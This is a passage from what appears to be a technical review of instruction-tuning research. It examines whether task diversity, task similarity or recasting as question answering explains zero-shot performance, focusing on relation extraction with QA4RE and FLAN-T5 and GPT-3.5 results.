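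They also added public task types one at a time while holding out news classification and inference. For news classification, intent classification alone raised the score from 17 to 49. Sentence-pair tasks then lowered it by 7 points, and several other types made little difference. Adding news classification itself at the end, as a check, raised the score from 50 to 81. For inference, sentence-pair tasks raised the score from 32 to 37 and intent classification raised it to 39, but nothing added after that helped.

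These results seem hard to reconcile with the strong form of the view. If the model were learning a general ability to follow instructions, most additions should have helped at least a little. Intent classification and news classification both require sorting a text into one of several listed categories, so the model may have learned that narrower skill instead. Relation extraction is not among ZeroPrompt's 19 task types, so the experiment can't show which of them, if any, would have helped with it.

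### Controlled experiments with small models

Adding a task to a real collection changes the text, skills and answer formats all at once, so some researchers use artificial tasks, where they can vary only the number of instructions. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used string rewriting, in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one sequence of letters with another. Models followed unseen rules once they had trained on enough different ones, even with very few examples of each. Variety also helped when some rules were much more common than others in training, which is encouraging for mixtures with rare tasks.

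*From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) reports that accuracy on unseen rules can rise suddenly as the number of training rules increases. The experiments used small six-layer models, trained from scratch on a fixed total of one million examples divided among different numbers of rules. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always generalised. But all the rules involved the same kind of operation, so a new rule is closer to a new list of relation labels than to a new task type. The result is therefore no reason to expect that a thousand varied tasks will be enough for relation extraction.

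*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (October 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Meng, Yang and colleagues trained four-layer models to compute properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. In [3, 1, 4, 2], for example, two numbers are followed by a smaller one, and no number matches its position. They trained each model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 properties and tested it on 16 others. Going from 1 to 16 training properties raised zero-shot accuracy only from 12.25% to 16.72%. Always giving the most common answer for each property would have scored 32.83%. In a separate experiment with 20 training tasks, accuracy on three unseen tasks was 0%.

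This is weaker evidence against the view than it looks. In these models, a single token specifies which property to compute, and the models have had no training on what the token for an unseen property means. A large language model, by contrast, has already learned every word of "count the numbers that are in their own place" in pretraining. The failure shows that training on related problems is not enough when the prompt contains no usable description of the new one, but it has little bearing on whether large models can follow a description written in familiar words.

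The study's other results may carry over better, because they don't depend on the model guessing the meaning of a new token. Meng and colleagues gave models 20 training examples of a new integer task, subtracting one. A model that had already trained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72.24% accuracy. Without the add-one task, accuracy was 16.62%, although removing a task also changed how much practice the others received. With 16 tasks, accuracy fell to 21.02%, even though the add-one task was still included. This was partly because each task received less training, as doubling the training raised accuracy to 36.12%. So a closely related task helped a great deal, but including unrelated tasks could reduce that benefit.

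More varied training did seem to improve the models' internal representations. Meng and colleagues froze the permutation models and trained linear predictors to estimate each unseen property from their activations. The share of variance these predictors explained rose from 0.207 with one training property to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 with sixteen, compared with 0.215 for an untrained model. A model can thus encode some of the information a new task needs and still not use it when given that task.

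Other recent work mostly studies variety in instructions rather than in task types. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and an arithmetic game called General Points. Varying the prompts during fine-tuning greatly improved performance when the instructions later changed. With a fixed prompt, the models seem to have learned to ignore the instructions. This supports part of the mechanism behind the view, since varied prompts made the instructions useful during training, but the changed instructions were for the same two games.

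*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a much more varied collection, with about 18 million instruction templates that a model fills in from pretraining documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the resulting instructions. The number of different templates in use grows roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates. A collection this broad may miss few task types, but relation extraction could still be very rare in it, and the number of templates doesn't measure how much practice a model gets at that task.

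## The view that a few similar or question-answering tasks do most of the work

A large mixture may help because it is varied, or because it is more likely to contain the few tasks that a given new task draws on. If the second explanation is right, it matters more which tasks are in the mixture than how many there are. Researchers have argued for two versions of this view. One is that question answering transfers to almost any other task, and the other is that a training task helps only as far as it resembles the new one. Question answering makes up a large share of the early mixtures, so if the first version is right, models trained on them should do well at relation extraction. If the second is right, they should do poorly, because those mixtures contain hardly anything like relation extraction.

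### A few key tasks against the full mixture

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, found that training on a small number of key tasks beat training on the full set, and that removing the key tasks lowered scores substantially. Most of the key tasks were question answering. Zhou and colleagues identified them by measuring pairwise transfer, training a model on one task, testing it on another, and repeating this for many pairs. They did this without looking at the test tasks, then changed how often the model trained on each task. They argue that question answering helps because it teaches general knowledge useful for many other tasks.

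Lee, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Matters, a Simple yet Effective Task Selection Approach in Instruction Tuning*, used the transfer scores in a different way. For each of 11 test datasets from T0's held-out task types, they picked the five training tasks with the highest transfer scores and tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on those five. They started from T5, the base model behind T0:

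| Tasks used in tuning | Mean accuracy on 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | about 42 |
| Five random tasks | 43.9 |
| All 35 tasks (T0-3B) | 50.9 |
| Five tasks with the best transfer scores | 57.9 |

A model trained on five well-chosen tasks scored seven points higher than one trained on all 35, with about an eighth as many training examples. But the choice of tasks relied on scores from the test datasets, so the five-task score of 57.9 is closer to an upper limit than to what one could expect on a task without labelled data.

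About half of T0's training datasets are question answering, so a random five should usually include two or three of them. Yet the random five raised accuracy by only about two points, so question answering in general does not seem to be enough. The same proportion makes Zhou and colleagues' finding a little less striking, since about half the tasks in any list drawn from this collection would be question answering by chance.

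### One task against a whole mixture

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, tested an extreme case of training a model on one dataset with one prompt. They trained 296 of these models, which they call experts, one for each prompt of 36 training datasets, with up to 50,000 examples each. Training left T5's original 3 billion parameters fixed and changed only small added layers with about 100 million parameters. Seven of the 296 experts had a higher mean accuracy than T0-3B on the 11 test datasets.

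The best expert had trained on Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice dataset about the likely causes and effects of events in everyday stories. It averaged 54.6, against 51.4 for T0-3B in the same tests. The last column below gives the score of whichever expert did best on each dataset:

| Task type | Dataset | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert | Best of 296 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | RTE | 60.6 | 49.5 | 70.3 |
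| Inference | CommitmentBank | 48.8 | 49.5 | 70.1 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 35.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 3 | 33.5 | 36.4 | 42.1 |
| Sentence completion | COPA | 75.1 | 89.6 | 92.9 |
| Sentence completion | HellaSwag | 27.2 | 43.8 | 55.0 |
| Sentence completion | StoryCloze | 84.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Coreference | Winogrande | 50.9 | 56.7 | 64.4 |
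| Coreference | WSC | 65.0 | 57.0 | 65.8 |
| Word sense | WiC | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |
| **Mean** | | **51.4** | **54.6** | **63.4** |

The Cosmos QA expert outscored T0-3B on eight of the 11 datasets, but its higher mean comes entirely from the three sentence completion datasets, where it gained 12 to 17 points on each. On the other eight datasets it averaged 46.3, a point below T0-3B's 47.3. It lost 11 points on RTE and 8 on WSC. RTE and WiC each have two possible answers, and on both this expert did no better than guessing.

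Selection also favored the expert, because it was the best of 296 on these same datasets. A fairer test is the 13 BIG-bench tasks that Jang and colleagues also ran. The expert averaged 48.1 on them, against 46.8 for T0-3B, but it scored higher on only six of the 13, and on one of those by 0.04 points.

Choosing the best expert for each dataset gives 63.4, above the 11-billion-parameter T0 at 60.8. This choice again requires the test labels, and the highest of 296 scores will be partly luck. Still, the gap between 51.4 and 63.4 suggests that for many test datasets, training on one task from the mixture was better preparation than training on the whole mixture. Picking experts at random gives only 43.7, so a model trained on one arbitrary task is usually much worse than one trained on all of them.

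### What the best experts have in common

Jang and colleagues compared the experts by task type and found that multiple-choice question answering generally transferred best. Three datasets that require common sense, Cosmos QA, Social IQa and DREAM, did consistently well. They suspect that multiple choice did well because all 11 test datasets are classification tasks, which require some form of question answering.

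If so, the ranking depends on the tests as much as on the training tasks, and their text-generation results support this. On eight new generation tasks, such as simplifying a passage or writing a haiku, the best expert was trained on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries. It averaged 44.8, compared with 38.0 for T0-3B. On the 11 classification datasets, the same expert scored 9 points below T0-3B.

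Sentence completion fits this pattern because all three of its datasets involve picking a likely cause, effect or continuation, which is close to what Cosmos QA requires. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a different skill, because a statement can be plausible without following from the text. Similarity to the test task therefore seems to explain these scores better than the label "question answering" does.

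Two similar question-answering datasets can transfer differently. The best Social IQa expert scored 61.3 on RTE, 12 points above the Cosmos QA expert. Jang and colleagues also trained a model on Cosmos QA with all of its prompts, this time updating all the parameters. Its mean score of 53.5 was similar to the single-prompt expert's, but it scored ten points higher on RTE (59.7) and 14 points lower on WSC (42.9). Differences this large make it hard to tell from one or two experts what a model learns from a dataset.

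### New task types and new datasets of familiar types

Comparing test tasks that have a closely related task in training with those that don't shows more directly how much the related task helps. The three levels of test data in the OPT-IML experiments allow this comparison. With the sampling limit that Iyer and colleagues chose for their final models, zero-shot question-answering scores were 69.3 on new datasets and 87.6 on new items from training datasets. The corresponding summarisation scores were 18.1 and 31.3. Training on the dataset itself seems to help a good deal beyond training on other datasets for the same type of task, though the new datasets may simply be harder.

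We can't tell from the scores how much worse models do on a wholly held-out task type, because each type appears at only some of the levels. Grammar correction was held out and scored 86.1, well above question answering on new datasets, probably because a corrected sentence is mostly the same as the original and the measure gives higher scores for overlapping words.

Changing the mixture while keeping the test tasks fixed is more informative. Iyer and colleagues did this by varying the proportions of the collections they had merged. In one alternative mixture, FLAN's share of the examples rose from 5% to 25%, and the score on its held-out task types rose from 79.2 to 91.2. The score on new FLAN datasets of familiar types rose from 17.8 to 21.4, while the score on FLAN datasets already in training fell slightly. Neither mixture contained tasks of the held-out types, but the added examples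 shared FLAN's style of prompt with them. Other proportions changed too, including that of T0's prompt pool, so FLAN's larger share may not be the only cause. But scores on the held-out types from Super-NaturalInstructions stayed between 51 and 55 whether that collection supplied 25% or 71% of the examples.

Dissimilar data can also hurt performance. When Iyer and colleagues made dialogues 0.5% of the mixture, zero-shot scores fell from 58.9 to 51.9 on stereotype detection and from 17.2 to 10.4 on word analogies, two task types held out of training. The model had become worse at answering in the required form. With five solved examples in the prompt, toxicity detection declined in a similar way, mainly on tasks that require special decision words instead of "yes" or "no". The direct prompt for relation extraction also requires special words, such as `per:cities_of_residence`, so it may be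 especially sensitive to the other data in the mixture.

### Measuring similarity from instructions

"Similar" has so far been a matter of judgement. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a calculation that uses only the instructions and needs no examples of the new task. First, they put the same placeholder into every instruction where the text of an item would go, so that only the description of the task counts. An embedding model then turns each instruction into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

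$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example with relation extraction as the new task:

| Instruction | Vector | Cosine with the first |
|---|---|---|
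| Which relation holds between the two entities? | (2, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Which of these topics fits the text? | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Write a summary of the text. | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 |

Each vector has length 3. For the second instruction, the numerator is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8, so the score is 8 / (3×3) = 0.89. Lee and colleagues calculate this score between the new task's instructions and those of every training task, then tune the model on only the five highest-scoring tasks.

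With an off-the-shelf embedding model, this method averaged 55.7 on the 11 test datasets, compared with 50.9 for T0-3B. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the embedding model on T0's instructions so that two instructions for the same task score close to 1 and instructions from different task types score close to 0. This raised the average to 58.0, about the same as selection by transfer scores, but without using any test results.

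The method's results depend on details that have little to do with how similar two tasks are. Embedding whole items instead of instructions lowered the mean from 55.7 to 50.6. Some of T0's instructions change the task, for example by having the model write a document that would fit a given summary. When Lee and colleagues skipped the step that cleans up the instructions, the better version's mean fell from 58.0 to 52.4, and its StoryCloze score fell from 95.9 to 48.4, which is no better than guessing.

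The choice of embedding model matters just as much. Jang and colleagues had used a similar method to choose an expert, comparing 32 unlabelled test items with stored training items. Of the 13 off-the-shelf embedding models they tried, only two gave a higher mean score than T0-3B's, and three did worse than choosing experts at random.

### Whether more tasks help or hurt

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of selected tasks. Accuracy rose up to five of T0's 35 tasks and then declined. For Super-NaturalInstructions, the best number was 70 out of 756. These results may differ from those of the experiments in which scores kept rising as mixtures grew because those experiments used one model for many different new tasks, so each added task could have been related to at least one of them. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each new task, so an irrelevant training task could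 only take up training time or interfere.

There is some evidence of interference even on familiar tasks. On new items from the 36 training datasets, Jang and colleagues' method of choosing an expert averaged 57.7, while T0-3B averaged 47.3. They caution that models with more than 11 billion parameters may show less interference because they have more capacity. Neither study tuned a model of that size, and current models are far larger, so the finding that five tasks beat 35 may well apply only to small models.

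### Similar examples early in training

The studies described so far treat each task as a unit. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that tasks are human categories and that similarity between individual examples is a better guide. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 on a reduced FLAN collection with 1,600 training tasks and measured its loss on other tasks. Loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

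They scored each training example by combining its average cosine distance to all test examples with its distance to the nearest one. They then trained on the same examples in different orders. Test loss fell fastest and furthest when the nearest examples came first, and the farthest-first order did worse than a random one. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks.

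In a further experiment with over a million available examples, He and colleagues compared two runs that began with the data least similar to the test items. One run used only such data, while the other later moved on to similar examples. At around step 950, when the second run reached those examples, its loss fell below that of the first. This is better evidence than the comparison of training orders, because the two runs differ in whether the model ever trained on examples closely related to the test items. He and colleagues conclude that this kind of generalisation is not truly "zero-shot".

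They also found that much of the improvement comes very early. On Super-NaturalInstructions, scores on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first 160 examples. The model can hardly have learned many new skills from so few examples, so it may mostly have been learning what form an answer should take.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model and only a few runs, and that their similarity measure has no strong theoretical basis. They also relied on loss instead of accuracy, which is a serious limitation.

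### How well similarity predicts gains

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training examples closer to a target task are more useful. They sorted a large pool of instructions into ten groups by distance from sample items of the target task, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group, and repeated this for five targets, including school mathematics and programming. If similarity matters, the model trained on the nearest group should do best and the one trained on the farthest group should do worst.

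With embeddings, the relationship was weak and inconsistent, and on some targets the farthest group had the lowest loss. A measure based on gradients did much better, with distance consistently predicting loss on the target. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would change the model's parameters, so two examples count as similar if training on them would change the model in similar ways. This measure requires solved examples of the target task, however, and a compute-intensive pass over the whole pool.

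Lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. In the nearest group, examples chosen with a standard embedding model led to better test performance than those chosen by gradients on four of the five targets, despite much higher loss. This weakens He and colleagues' case, because they measured only loss. Nayak and colleagues also found that randomly chosen examples often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the training set was larger. With newer models, the link between distance and test performance was less consistent. A random sample from a modern pool is already varied, which may be why careful selection adds little.

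### A task type with no close relative

Selecting tasks by similarity helps only if the pool contains useful ones, because the calculation always returns a top five, even if none of them is much like the new task. Lee and colleagues' model scored about as well as guessing on two BIG-bench tasks, syllogisms and judging whether two neighbouring lines of film dialogue have the same speaker. They suspect that T0's collection lacked informative tasks for these two.

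WiC, the word-sense dataset, is perhaps the clearest case. The best of 296 experts scored 58.9 on it, where guessing scores 50. On StoryCloze, also a two-option task, the best expert scored 97.5. So even choosing among the experts by their test scores would not have found a training task that prepared this model well for WiC. The base model may also have lacked the skill, in which case no related training task would have helped.

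Whether relation extraction is in the same position depends on which tasks count as related to it. In its direct form, it requires choosing one label from a list, as topic classification does. In the ZeroPrompt experiments, intent classification greatly helped with news classification, so a related task can help a lot even if it shares only the form. But the skill relation extraction requires is closer to inference, which T0's training mixture left out.

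This also matters for the lettered version of the task, QA4RE, which is multiple choice but requires the model to pick the option that can be *inferred* from the sentence. The Cosmos QA expert was trained on up to 50,000 multiple-choice examples and still did no better than guessing on RTE. Such training might teach a model to choose a plausible option over one that the text supports. The model could then correctly choose residence for the sentence about Ana Silva of Porto, but it might also choose residence for a sentence that merely mentions a person and a city, when the correct answer is that they have no known relation.

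## The view that rare tasks should be recast as question answering

Users of a finished model can change the prompt but not the training mixture. On this view, a model can score low on a rare task because the prompt is unfamiliar, even when it has the skill, so rewriting the task as a question should recover some of the lost performance.

The main test of this view is QA4RE, which raised the average scores of all six instruction-tuned models in its main experiment by 2.7 to 8.6 points. However, the gains differed a lot between datasets and depended heavily on the wording of the answer options.

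### Earlier attempts to turn tasks into questions

Researchers posed relation extraction as question answering well before instruction tuning. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, had crowd workers write roughly ten questions, such as "Where did X study?", for each of 120 relations. The model had to copy the answer from a sentence, or give no answer if the sentence didn't contain one. On relations absent from training, it reached an F1 of 41%, while an ordinary relation extraction system scored zero.

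The question form contributed little to this by itself. A model trained with one question per relation scored 33.9%, and a model given only the relation's name, such as "educated at", scored 33.4%. Training on several wordings of each question raised the score to 39.6%, and asking three questions at test time raised it to 41.1%. All of these models had trained on 84 other relations, so relation extraction was not a rare task for them.

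*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) posed ten tasks as questions, including translation, summarisation and relation extraction on the data from Levy and colleagues. A model trained on relation extraction alone had an F1 of 15.6 on unseen relations. Training on all ten tasks together raised this to 28.0, or to 34.7 when the model first trained on reading comprehension alone. Practice at answering questions therefore seems to have helped with relation extraction once both tasks had the same form. However, joint training lowered the translation score from 25.5 to 16.1.

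Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, object to recasting everything as questions. They argue that questions have almost nothing in common except the question mark, and that recasting is likely to help transfer between two tasks only if they are already very similar. They accept that it worked for relation extraction, which was recast as reading comprehension. If they are right, the share of question answering in a mixture matters less than whether some of the questions require the same skill as the rare task.

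Even within question answering, however, a model can do very badly on an unfamiliar answer format. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFIEDQA*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on four formats: copying an answer from a passage, answering freely, multiple choice, and yes or no. It averaged 60.7 on 12 new datasets, compared with 24.2 to 45.8 for models trained on a single format. When they removed BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset, from training, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 90.2% to 8.3%. That is far below guessing, so the model was presumably not answering "yes" or "no".

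General training on question answering may add little once a model has been trained on the right kind of question. In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) rewrote 43 classification datasets as yes/no questions and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. On datasets unlike those it was trained on, the model ranked true cases above false ones more reliably than a UnifiedQA model of the same size, by 3.3 points on average. Starting from UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on many kinds of question, added only another 1.1 points.

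*Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022) describes UniMC, which comes closest to QA4RE in form because it treats every task as multiple choice. The input has a blank before each option, and the model picks the option whose blank is most likely to hold "yes". After training on 14 multiple-choice datasets, UniMC averaged 78.6 across five other kinds of task, such as inference and sentiment analysis. Without that training, it averaged 38.4, the same as guessing. The trained model has 235 million parameters and beat FLAN, which is nearly 600 times larger, on 12 of 17 datasets.

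The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain this result. A version of UniMC that let the options influence one another inside the network scored only 39.1, apparently after the same training. The evaluation also included no version trained on the same data in another format, and no test on relation extraction.

### From a low task share to weak performance

Instruction tuning had improved the large models of 2022 on most zero-shot tasks, but Zhang and colleagues started from the fact that these models still did worse at relation extraction than a method that used a model with under a billion parameters. With the direct prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an average F1 of 47.6 and FLAN-T5 XXL had 46.5, compared with 50.1 for the small-model method.

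The direct prompt came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022). It reports that GPT-3 did not surpass small fine-tuned models on biomedical text, even with solved examples in its prompt. One weakness was GPT-3's handling of items that contain no relation.

The small-model method is itself a recasting, but into natural language inference. Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2021), in *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, put each candidate relation into words and had an inference model judge whether the text entails the result. For a text *x* with entities *e*₁ and *e*₂, the score of relation *r* is

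$$P_r = \delta_r(e_1, e_2)\,\max_{t \in T_r} P_{\text{NLI}}\big(x,\ t(e_1, e_2)\big)$$

Here *T<sub>r</sub>* is the set of templates for the relation, and *P*<sub>NLI</sub> is the probability that *x* entails the filled template. The factor δ is 1 if the relation allows entities of these types and 0 if it doesn't. The method returns the relation with the highest score, or "no relation" if no score exceeds 0.5.

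Zhang and colleagues attribute the large models' weakness at relation extraction to the task's rarity in their training. A model may have the skill but little training in using it on request. If so, a multiple-choice prompt should let it use its training in answering questions.

### How QA4RE builds a question

QA4RE builds questions like the earlier lettered one about Ana Silva of Porto. It first uses the factor δ from the formula above to remove every relation that doesn't allow the two entities' types, here a person and a city. It then fills the remaining templates with the two names and adds the no-relation option. After the model answers with a letter, QA4RE converts the letter back to a label, so C becomes `per:cities_of_residence`.

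The type filter does a lot of the work. Without it, the question would have 42 options, most of them absurd:

| Relation | Types it allows | Filled template | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `per:city_of_birth` | Person, city | Ana Silva was born in the city Porto | Yes |
| `per:cities_of_residence` | Person, city | Ana Silva lives in the city Porto | Yes |
| `per:country_of_birth` | Person, country | Ana Silva was born in the country Porto | No |
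| `per:spouse` | Person, person | Ana Silva is the spouse of Porto | No |
| `org:city_of_headquarters` | Organisation, city | Ana Silva has a headquarter in the city Porto | No |

QA4RE needs only one run of the model per item because all the options are in the same prompt. The inference method needs a separate run for every filled template and a threshold for deciding that no relation holds. QA4RE doesn't need that threshold because "no relation" is one of the options.

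Zhang and colleagues reused templates from earlier work, and some of these don't quite match their labels. The template for `per:charges`, for example, is "X is convicted of Y". If a sentence reports that someone has been charged but not yet tried, `per:charges` is the correct label, but the answer option made from its template is false. A model that interprets the option literally could then lose points.

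### The datasets, models and prompts

The experiment used four datasets: TACRED, its partly corrected version TACREV, its fully relabelled version Re-TACRED, and SemEval 2010 Task 8. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 random items from each test set to limit the cost of using OpenAI's models.

Three of the four datasets (TACRED, TACREV and Re-TACRED) consist largely of the same sentences, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. *Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2025) calls them three versions of TACRED and lists 15,509 test items for both TACRED and TACREV. The labels differ between versions, and *Re-TACRED* reports that 23.9% of the original labels were wrong. But an average over the four datasets still gives TACRED's sentences three-quarters of the weight.

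SemEval is the only independent test. Unlike the others, it doesn't provide entity types, so the filter can't remove any options and every question has 19. Nine relations appear in both directions, such as "X has the effect Y" and "Y has the effect X", and the last option is that the two entities have no known relation.

The main experiment used six models, all weak by current standards. Two were FLAN-T5 models, XL (3 billion parameters) and XXL (11 billion), and four were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, including the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

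The comparison between the two prompts was fairly even. The type filter applied to both, as in the Ana Silva example. Zhang and colleagues chose the wording of both prompts using text-davinci-002 on 250 TACRED development items, then kept it for every model and dataset. For three of the GPT-3.5 models, they also restricted the output to pieces of the permitted labels or to the option letters, so made-up labels are unlikely to explain much of the difference for those three.

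### Average gains and exceptions

The table gives average F1 over the four datasets, followed by the change on each dataset when QA4RE replaced the direct prompt:

| Model | Direct | QA4RE | Gain | TACRED | Re-TACRED | TACREV | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.1 | 46.0 | +5.9 | −0.7 | +7.2 | +4.3 | +12.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 39.8 | 43.9 | +4.1 | +8.6 | +5.1 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
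| text-davinci-002 | 43.2 | 45.9 | +2.7 | +3.1 | +0.6 | +5.4 | +1.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.6 | 55.8 | +8.2 | +11.3 | +5.9 | +8.4 | +7.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | 46.6 | 54.3 | +7.7 | +2.7 | +20.2 | −2.2 | +10.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 46.5 | 55.1 | +8.6 | +4.6 | +12.1 | +2.6 | +14.9 |

QA4RE did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. It did slightly worse with ChatGPT on TACRED and with FLAN-T5 XL on TACREV. If the sample resembles TACRED as a whole, only about 200 of the 1,000 items state a relation, and four of those are enough to move recall by two points. A few items could therefore account for the two losses and the smallest gains. Zhang and colleagues released the models' outputs, so anyone can work out how much of a given difference is due to chance.

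They also ran the FLAN-T5 models on the full test sets, where sampling error is much smaller. The average gains hardly changed, at 7.7 points for XL and 8.7 for XXL. XL's loss on TACREV shrank to 1.1 points.

The result also holds if TACRED's three versions count as one dataset. If their average had the same weight as SemEval, text-davinci-003 would gain about 8 points and FLAN-T5 XXL about 11.

FLAN-T5 XL scored 46.3 on Re-TACRED with the direct prompt and 66.5 with QA4RE, but its score on TACREV fell from 57.5 to 55.3. This difference is odd because the two datasets share so many sentences. The size of the gain must therefore depend partly on how each dataset defines and assigns its labels, which makes a gain on one dataset a poor guide to the gain on another, even when the text is nearly the same.

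### How far it beat the small-model method

With QA4RE, three of the six models (text-davinci-003, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-T5 XL) averaged higher than the small-model method's 50.1. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first time a large language model had beaten the best small-model approach by a large margin in zero-shot relation extraction.

Most of that margin comes from SemEval, where the small-model method scored 23.7 and the three large models scored between 42.5 and 44.1. On the three versions of TACRED, the small-model method averages 58.9, against 60.0 for text-davinci-003, 58.7 for FLAN-T5 XXL and 58.3 for FLAN-T5 XL. These averages are nearly tied, although the small model has 900 million parameters and XXL has 11 billion. Sainz and colleagues wrote their templates for TACRED, so the templates for SemEval and Re-TACRED had to come from a later paper.

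With a small amount of labelled data, the inference model would probably have scored higher than QA4RE on TACRED. Sainz and colleagues report an F1 of 53.0 for the same model with the default threshold of 0.5. When they set the threshold using 227 labelled items, about two for each relation plus some with no relation, F1 rose to 62.8 with no further training. The best zero-shot score with QA4RE was 59.4. The two studies used different samples of the test set, so the three-point gap is only suggestive.

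### The wording of the options

Since every option comes from a template, a badly written template could spoil the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried four sets of templates on TACRED. The examples below are for the relation between an organisation and its senior people, and the inference scores are for the same 900-million-parameter model as before:

| Template style | Example | Inference method | QA4RE, text-davinci-003 |
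|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete examples | X is a chairman/president/director of Y | 55 | 56.6 |
| Meaning of the relation | X is a high level member of Y | 49.4 | 59.4 |
| Label in a stock sentence | The relation between X and Y is top members or employees | 17.1 | 48.7 |
| Label words only | X organization top members or employees Y | 36.6 | 50.1 |

Text-davinci-003 scored 48.1 with the direct prompt, which uses no templates. QA4RE beat that score with all four template sets, and it was far less sensitive to wording than the inference method, whose score varied by 38 points between its best and worst sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that QA4RE is robust and suits fields such as medicine and finance, where expert-written templates are expensive.

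The same scores also suggest that, on this dataset and with this model, most of the gain required well-written options as well as the familiar format. All four sets of templates used the same lettered format, but the advantage over the direct prompt was 8.5 and 11.3 points for the two sets that people wrote with care, and only 0.6 and 2.0 points for the two made from the label alone. Applying the method to a new list of relations would probably require time spent on the templates.

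### Items with no relation

The main scores don't count correct no-relation answers, so Zhang and colleagues measured these separately for text-davinci-003 on TACRED. One measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all 42 labels so that a rare relation counts as much as a common one. QA4RE raised it from 45.3 to 58.9, compared with 55.0 for the inference method. QA4RE also raised micro F1 from 72.8 to 78.4 on the simpler decision of whether any relation holds.

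They did not report these measures for FLAN-T5, and its precision and recall on TACRED suggest a different picture:

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Direct | 36.9 | 68.8 | 48.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | QA4RE | 47.7 | 78.6 | 59.4 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Direct | 52.1 | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | QA4RE | 40.6 | 82.9 | 54.5 |

With QA4RE, both precision and recall improved for text-davinci-003. FLAN-T5 XXL found many more of the real relations, but its precision dropped by more than 11 points. Recall divided by precision gives the number of relations a model predicted for each real one. For XXL, this rose from 0.9 with the direct prompt to 2.0 with QA4RE. Because the model gives only one answer per item, at least half of the relations XXL predicted with QA4RE were for items that had none.

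This is the error to expect from a model that has learned to pick a plausible option over one the text supports. F1 still rose because the gain in recall outweighed the loss in precision. For filling a database, where a false fact may do more harm than a missing one, the direct prompt might have been the better choice with this model.

### Adding solved examples to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small few-shot test with text-davinci-003 on TACRED. They had four labelled examples of each relation, and used 100 development items to decide whether to put one, two or five examples in the prompt. The examples had the same entity types as the item being classified. They averaged the results over three random draws.

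F1 rose from 59.4 to 62.0 with QA4RE but fell from 48.1 to 46.2 with the direct prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples may have drawn the model towards the relations that appeared in them. It is unclear why the lettered format would protect against this, and a fall of two points on 1,000 items may not mean much.

The inference method made better use of the same data than other small-model methods did. Fine-tuned on four examples per relation, it scored 64.2 with its own templates, though only 51.2 with QA4RE's templates. The best of the other methods scored 30.2 with four examples per relation and 36.8 with 32, both well below QA4RE's score with no examples.

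### FLAN-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters

FLAN-T5 comes in five sizes, all trained on the same kind of mixture, so it allows a cleaner comparison of model size than the GPT-3.5 series does. These are the results on the full test sets, with gains calculated before rounding. The two columns on the right split the average gain into its parts:

| Parameters | Direct | QA4RE | Average gain | Gain on the three TACRED versions | Gain on SemEval |
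|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 18.1 | 23.7 | +5.6 | +8.9 | −4.4 |
| 250 million | 19.8 | 25.9 | +6.2 | +11.2 | −8.9 |
| 780 million | 33.5 | 40.5 | +7.1 | +10.2 | −2.2 |
| 3 billion | 45.3 | 52.9 | +7.7 | +6.8 | +10.1 |
| 11 billion | 45.2 | 53.9 | +8.7 | +6.6 | +14.9 |

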